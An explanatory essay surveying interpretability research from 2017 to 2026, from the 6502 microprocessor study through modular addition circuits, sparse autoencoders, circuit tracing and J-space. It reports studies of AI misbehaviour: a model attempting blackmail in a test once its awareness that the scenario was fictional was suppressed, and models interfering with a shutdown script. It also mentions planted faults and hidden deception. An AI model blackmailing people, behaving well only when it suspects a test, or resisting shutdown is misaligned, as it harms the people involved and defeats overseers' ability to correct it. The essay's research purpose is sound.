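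Explaining what training adds is harder. The researcher who wrote the group's 2026 overview admits that they don't fully understand any non-trivial example of it, and says that continued failure to find one they do understand would be a serious warning sign.

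## Attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks, 2017 to 2026

When researchers repeatedly fail to explain something, it may have no good explanation, or their methods may be too weak to find one. In 2017 two scientists tested the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, which engineers already understand completely.

### Neuroscience on a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of a nearly identical chip from an Atari games console, photographed the silicon, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and used this to build an exact simulation. Konrad Kording later wrote with Timothy Lillicrap about whether neural networks have short descriptions.

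Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor in a simulated chip while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and they could remove any transistor and rerun it. Researchers have this kind of access to neural networks, but no neuroscientist has it to a brain.

| Method | What it found | Why this explained little |
|---|---|---|
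| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and the other 385 stopped only some games | No transistor is specific to a game; each helps with simple steps such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The ones they examined had no direct connection with brightness |
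| Test whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another | Several real links between regions | It also found a false link and missed a real one |
| Reduce all the activity to six underlying patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals exist, but knowing about them doesn't reveal how the chip computes |

Engineering students learn a much better account of how the chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a few stored numbers or exchanges data with the rest of the machine. It adds two numbers with a row of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Even with complete data, the methods produced nothing close to this account, and since the account exists, the methods were at fault.

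One reason Jonas and Kording suggest is that starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so removing a transistor shows whether the game needs it but not what the transistor does. They thought the same test would have been more informative if the chip had only repeated one sum. Another is that the search for underlying patterns did not allow for parts made up of smaller parts.

The 6502 result weakens one argument for intractability, because a long run of failures may only show that the methods are poor. It should also make people cautious about claims of success, since most of the methods found real patterns that explained almost nothing about the chip. But a small team had designed the 6502 out of separate modules, so a short account of how it works certainly existed. Nobody knows whether such an account exists for a large trained network.

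*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that research on neural networks makes the same mistakes. Many studies locate a part of a network that affects some behaviour and treat this as an explanation, without working out what the part does. For example, researchers located layers of a language model that seemed to hold particular facts, but later work found that these locations were a poor guide to editing those facts.

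### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers have had one nearly complete success, with a small network that does a kind of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used addition in which totals start again from zero at 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17 (130 − 113).

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with a single layer and roughly 227,000 weights. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but got most of the other sums wrong. Around the 10,000th pass through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

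Neel Nanda found that the network places the numbers on circles. On one circle, each number is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees, past the previous one. Ignoring whole turns, 70 is at 242 degrees and 60 is at 156. These angles add up to 398 degrees, which is the same as 38 degrees, the position of 17.

The network represents an angle A by two numbers, cos A and sin A. It gets those of the combined angle from two identities taught in school:

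cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The score is 1 if they match exactly and lower otherwise.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that a single circle is imprecise because near misses score almost as high as the answer. If each step were 1/113 of a turn, 17 would score 1 and 18 would score 0.998. Longer steps separate 17 from 18 but bring other numbers close to 17. The network therefore uses five circles with different steps and adds up their scores. The table simplifies this by giving all five equal weight.

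| Possible answer | Step of 14/113 | 35/113 | 41/113 | 42/113 | 52/113 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The number 25 is almost indistinguishable from 17 on the first circle, but the second circle rules it out.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A formula with one cosine for each circle explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly followed a single circle, and replacing their activity with simple formulas did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five circles from the scores greatly increased the error. When only the five circles were kept, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the remaining activity had been slightly harmful.

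The account also explains the sudden improvement. The network built its circles gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while still getting new sums wrong. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers by steadily shrinking the weights.

This explanation is short, covers nearly everything the network does and correctly predicts the effects of damaging it. It shows that a trained network can be understood. But addition has a neat mathematical structure that most of a chatbot's tasks lack. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that analyzing this one small task took a lot of manual work.

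### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that a very similar network can learn a different procedure. They called Nanda's procedure the Clock. Their networks learned sums that wrap around to 0 at 59. In one network, they fixed the attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each input contributes, so that both numbers always counted equally. This removed the easiest way to multiply the cosines and sines.

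The network instead used the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint of 5 and 8, and so do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the network picked the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the procedure its name.

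The Pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Using several circles mostly makes up for this. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent.

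In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both procedures as versions of one method. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. In their theory, the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number at which sums wrap around to zero. They confirmed this in several kinds of network.

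Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. In the first layer of hidden units, both networks arranged the numbers in the same flat disc, as the Pizza procedure would. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

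If they are right, similar networks do learn similar things, and researchers can reuse more of their explanations. One would also expect a young science to correct its earlier accounts. Still, the Clock account had passed demanding tests, and nearly three years later researchers agreed about the circles but were still arguing about how this tiny network combines two numbers.

Addition is messier in a language model. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied a two-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 on 64 kinds of sum, defined by how many digits each number had. For each kind, Sun measured how much the model relied on each of some 79,000 internal connections. By this measure, the sums fell into about five families, including one in which the first number was longer and one in which the second was. Swapping the numbers sometimes changed the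 accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so the model doesn't consistently treat 12 + 3,456 and 3,456 + 12 as the same problem.

The number of families depends on how similar two patterns of connections must be to count as the same family. A loose standard gives one family and the strictest gives 64. Asking which procedure the model uses may therefore be misleading, since it has many overlapping ones.

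### Sparse autoencoders and what they miss

In a language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose two units represent three concepts by the activity patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the two units together identify it. But the first unit responds to all three concepts, so its activity is hard to interpret on its own.

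A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It converts the model's activity, h, into a much longer list of numbers called features, and then uses them to produce a reconstruction, h′. Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖h − h′‖² + a penalty for active features

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty keeps all but a few features at zero at any moment. People can often tell what a feature stands for. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "related to sports".

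In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the internal activity of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When researchers artificially strengthened it, Claude described itself as the bridge. But the features explained only about two-thirds of the variation in the model's activity. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

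The part of a model's activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects what the model can do. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activity. When researchers replaced some of that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Bigger autoencoders leave out less, but in another study that year, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that they mostly do badly on the same passages of text as small ones. A simple formula could predict about half of the error from the model's original activity, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. Some of the network's structure apparently doesn't fit the assumption that activity is a sum of a few features.

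In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using autoencoders to detect harmful requests. The simplest detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activity, with the weights trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Detectors that used autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap, and the team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority.

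A probe could easily find the information, so the network contained it and the autoencoder had lost some of it. This is evidence of a limit in the method, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can understand the network.

### Following the steps of one answer

Features don't show the steps a model takes from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing those steps and used it on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's hidden units. For a given prompt, they then graphed how strongly each active feature influenced the others, with separate entries for whatever the features missed.

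When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". To add 36 and 59, Claude combined two calculations to get 95. One put the total roughly in the low nineties, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ended in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one.

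The researchers could change a step and see the expected change in the answer, which is much better evidence than a pattern that merely accompanies a behaviour. They also produced an account of the addition that nobody would have got by asking the model.

However, the researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph showed only part of the computation, and the method did not explain why attention moved information from one word to another. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The researchers also chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so their success rate does not show that they had explained a quarter of what Claude does.

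In 2026, Yin's team reported a method that looks for connections between features by statistical regression on recorded activity, so it doesn't have to alter the model to test each connection. In tests on 16 artificial networks whose circuits were already known and on one well-studied task in a real model, it was about as accurate as leading methods and much faster. The team also applied it to models with up to nine billion weights.

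Testing a method on networks with known circuits is the kind of check Jonas and Kording recommended. But regression shows which features predict others, and one of the methods that gave Jonas and Kording misleading results on the microprocessor also inferred influence from prediction. Yin and colleagues accept that their method maps the strongest dependencies and does not measure exact causes. Their work reduces the computation needed to find circuits but does not show that circuits explain more of a model's behaviour.

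### Training networks that are easier to read

In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried changing the network instead of the tools used to study it. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to trace.

One task was to end a piece of quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark, single or double, has to match the opening one. In one model, a hidden unit detected the opening mark and another recorded whether it was single or double. Attention in a later layer found that mark and copied its type to the end of the text. This circuit still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task without it.

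For a set of simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights were also hard to keep readable.

So at least some of the difficulty comes from how people train networks, and better training could reduce it. This supports the youth explanation, but ordinary networks may owe part of their efficiency to the overlapping arrangements that make them hard to read. If so, developers with a fixed budget will always have to choose between a more readable model and a more capable one. Larger sparse models offered a better compromise between readability and capability in these experiments, but nobody has shown that this holds for models close to the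 size of a modern chatbot.

### The words a model has in mind

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) described a part of Claude's activity that researchers can read as words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many texts. This gives a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment. J-space is the paper's name for the activity that such small combinations can describe.

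According to *No Space Like J-Space*, thezvi's account of the experiments, J-space typically holds about 25 concepts at a time. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks many of these overlap, so the number of separate ideas may be closer to six.

The experiments show that these concepts affect the model's answers. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that when researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer to a question about the number of legs on a spider changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Because this single replacement changed all four answers correctly, it is strong evidence that the researchers had identified the pattern correctly.

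With J-space fully suppressed, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer summarise, rhyme or reason through several steps. In one test it continued a Spanish passage in good Spanish, but misidentified the language as French and the author, Gabriel García Márquez, as Victor Hugo.

This result is impressive, but the method leaves a lot out. Gurnee and colleagues describe J-space as a small part of the model's activity on top of much more automatic processing. Since Claude can write good Spanish without J-space, reading J-space can't explain how it does so. The lens may also miss ideas that a short list of words can't express.

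Examining J-space has already been useful for safety. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail a supervisor. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in J-space before the model wrote anything. When researchers suppressed these words, The Decoder reports, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had depended partly on detecting that the situation was not real, and researchers might never have learned this from its answers alone.

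The paper borrows the idea of a global workspace from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene helped to develop. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, that the researchers were still revising the report while discussing it with them, partly in response to their questions. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* complains that the work will probably never go through formal peer review, calls J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness, and warns that experiments on language models are very hard to control.

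The objection about consciousness doesn't matter much here, because researchers can use J-space to study a model without believing it is conscious. The worry about controls is more relevant. Researchers outside Anthropic need to repeat the experiments on other models before anyone can know how general the result is.

### Amodei's forecast and Hendrycks's objection

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bet that within five to ten years researchers would be able to scan an advanced model for problems, much as doctors use MRI. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei was encouraged by the work on features and circuits, and by an exercise in which teams looked for a fault that colleagues had deliberately put into a model. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

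Researchers had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small one might contain a billion concepts. He mainly feared that very powerful AI would arrive before the tools to understand it were ready.

His forecast doesn't depend on anyone explaining a whole network, just as a doctor can see a tumour on a brain scan without knowing how the brain produces speech. The blackmail test is a good example of the diagnosis he had in mind, but researchers would need many more like it before they could claim to detect most problems. They would also struggle to know what share of the problems a tool had caught, because nobody has a complete list.

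A month later Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued against this approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They think complex systems such as brains and the weather don't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and they doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte of weights into an explanation a person could grasp. They also point to years of promising methods that led to little. For example, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how a 70-billion-weight model answers multiple-choice questions, and their account only partly held up when they changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from large-scale patterns of activity and work down.

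The argument about compression is serious, though some of that terabyte probably consists of facts that an explanation of the model's procedures could leave out. The argument from slow progress is weaker, because the methods used on the microprocessor failed just as badly, even though we have a good explanation of how a microprocessor works. The 2026 results partly support the preference for larger patterns. The Jacobian lens is used to find patterns spread across many units, and Anthropic learned about the blackmail test from those patterns without tracing a full circuit.

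### Complete explanations or useful tools

Interpretability researchers now disagree about whether to keep seeking complete explanations. Nanda, who had worked out the addition network, said in 2025 that the most ambitious version of interpretability he had once hoped for was probably dead. That December, his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team planned to choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first, and judge its work by whether it helped with a measurable task.

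An earlier investigation shows why they found this attractive. In another group's tests, some AI models had interfered with a script meant to shut them down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Nanda and a colleague examined this behaviour in a Gemini model by reading its written reasoning and changing its instructions, without examining its weights. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority, and it stopped interfering once they made clear that it had to allow the shutdown.

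Gao defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that very different processes inside a model can produce the same behaviour, so researchers may need to understand the mechanism to tell them apart. An honest model and one waiting for a chance to deceive, for example, could pass all the same tests. Gao also expects an understanding of mechanisms to carry over to future models better than tools that happen to work on current ones. He thinks researchers can measure their progress by removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the circuit still works.

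That last test is useful but not decisive, as the long argument about the addition network shows. Gao's best examples also come from small models that OpenAI trained specially to be readable. He makes a stronger case about dangers that nobody has anticipated. A probe for harmful requests needs examples of harmful requests to learn from, and nobody can supply examples of a problem they haven't thought of. A complete explanation of a model would reveal such a problem without examples, but nobody has a complete explanation of any chatbot in general use.
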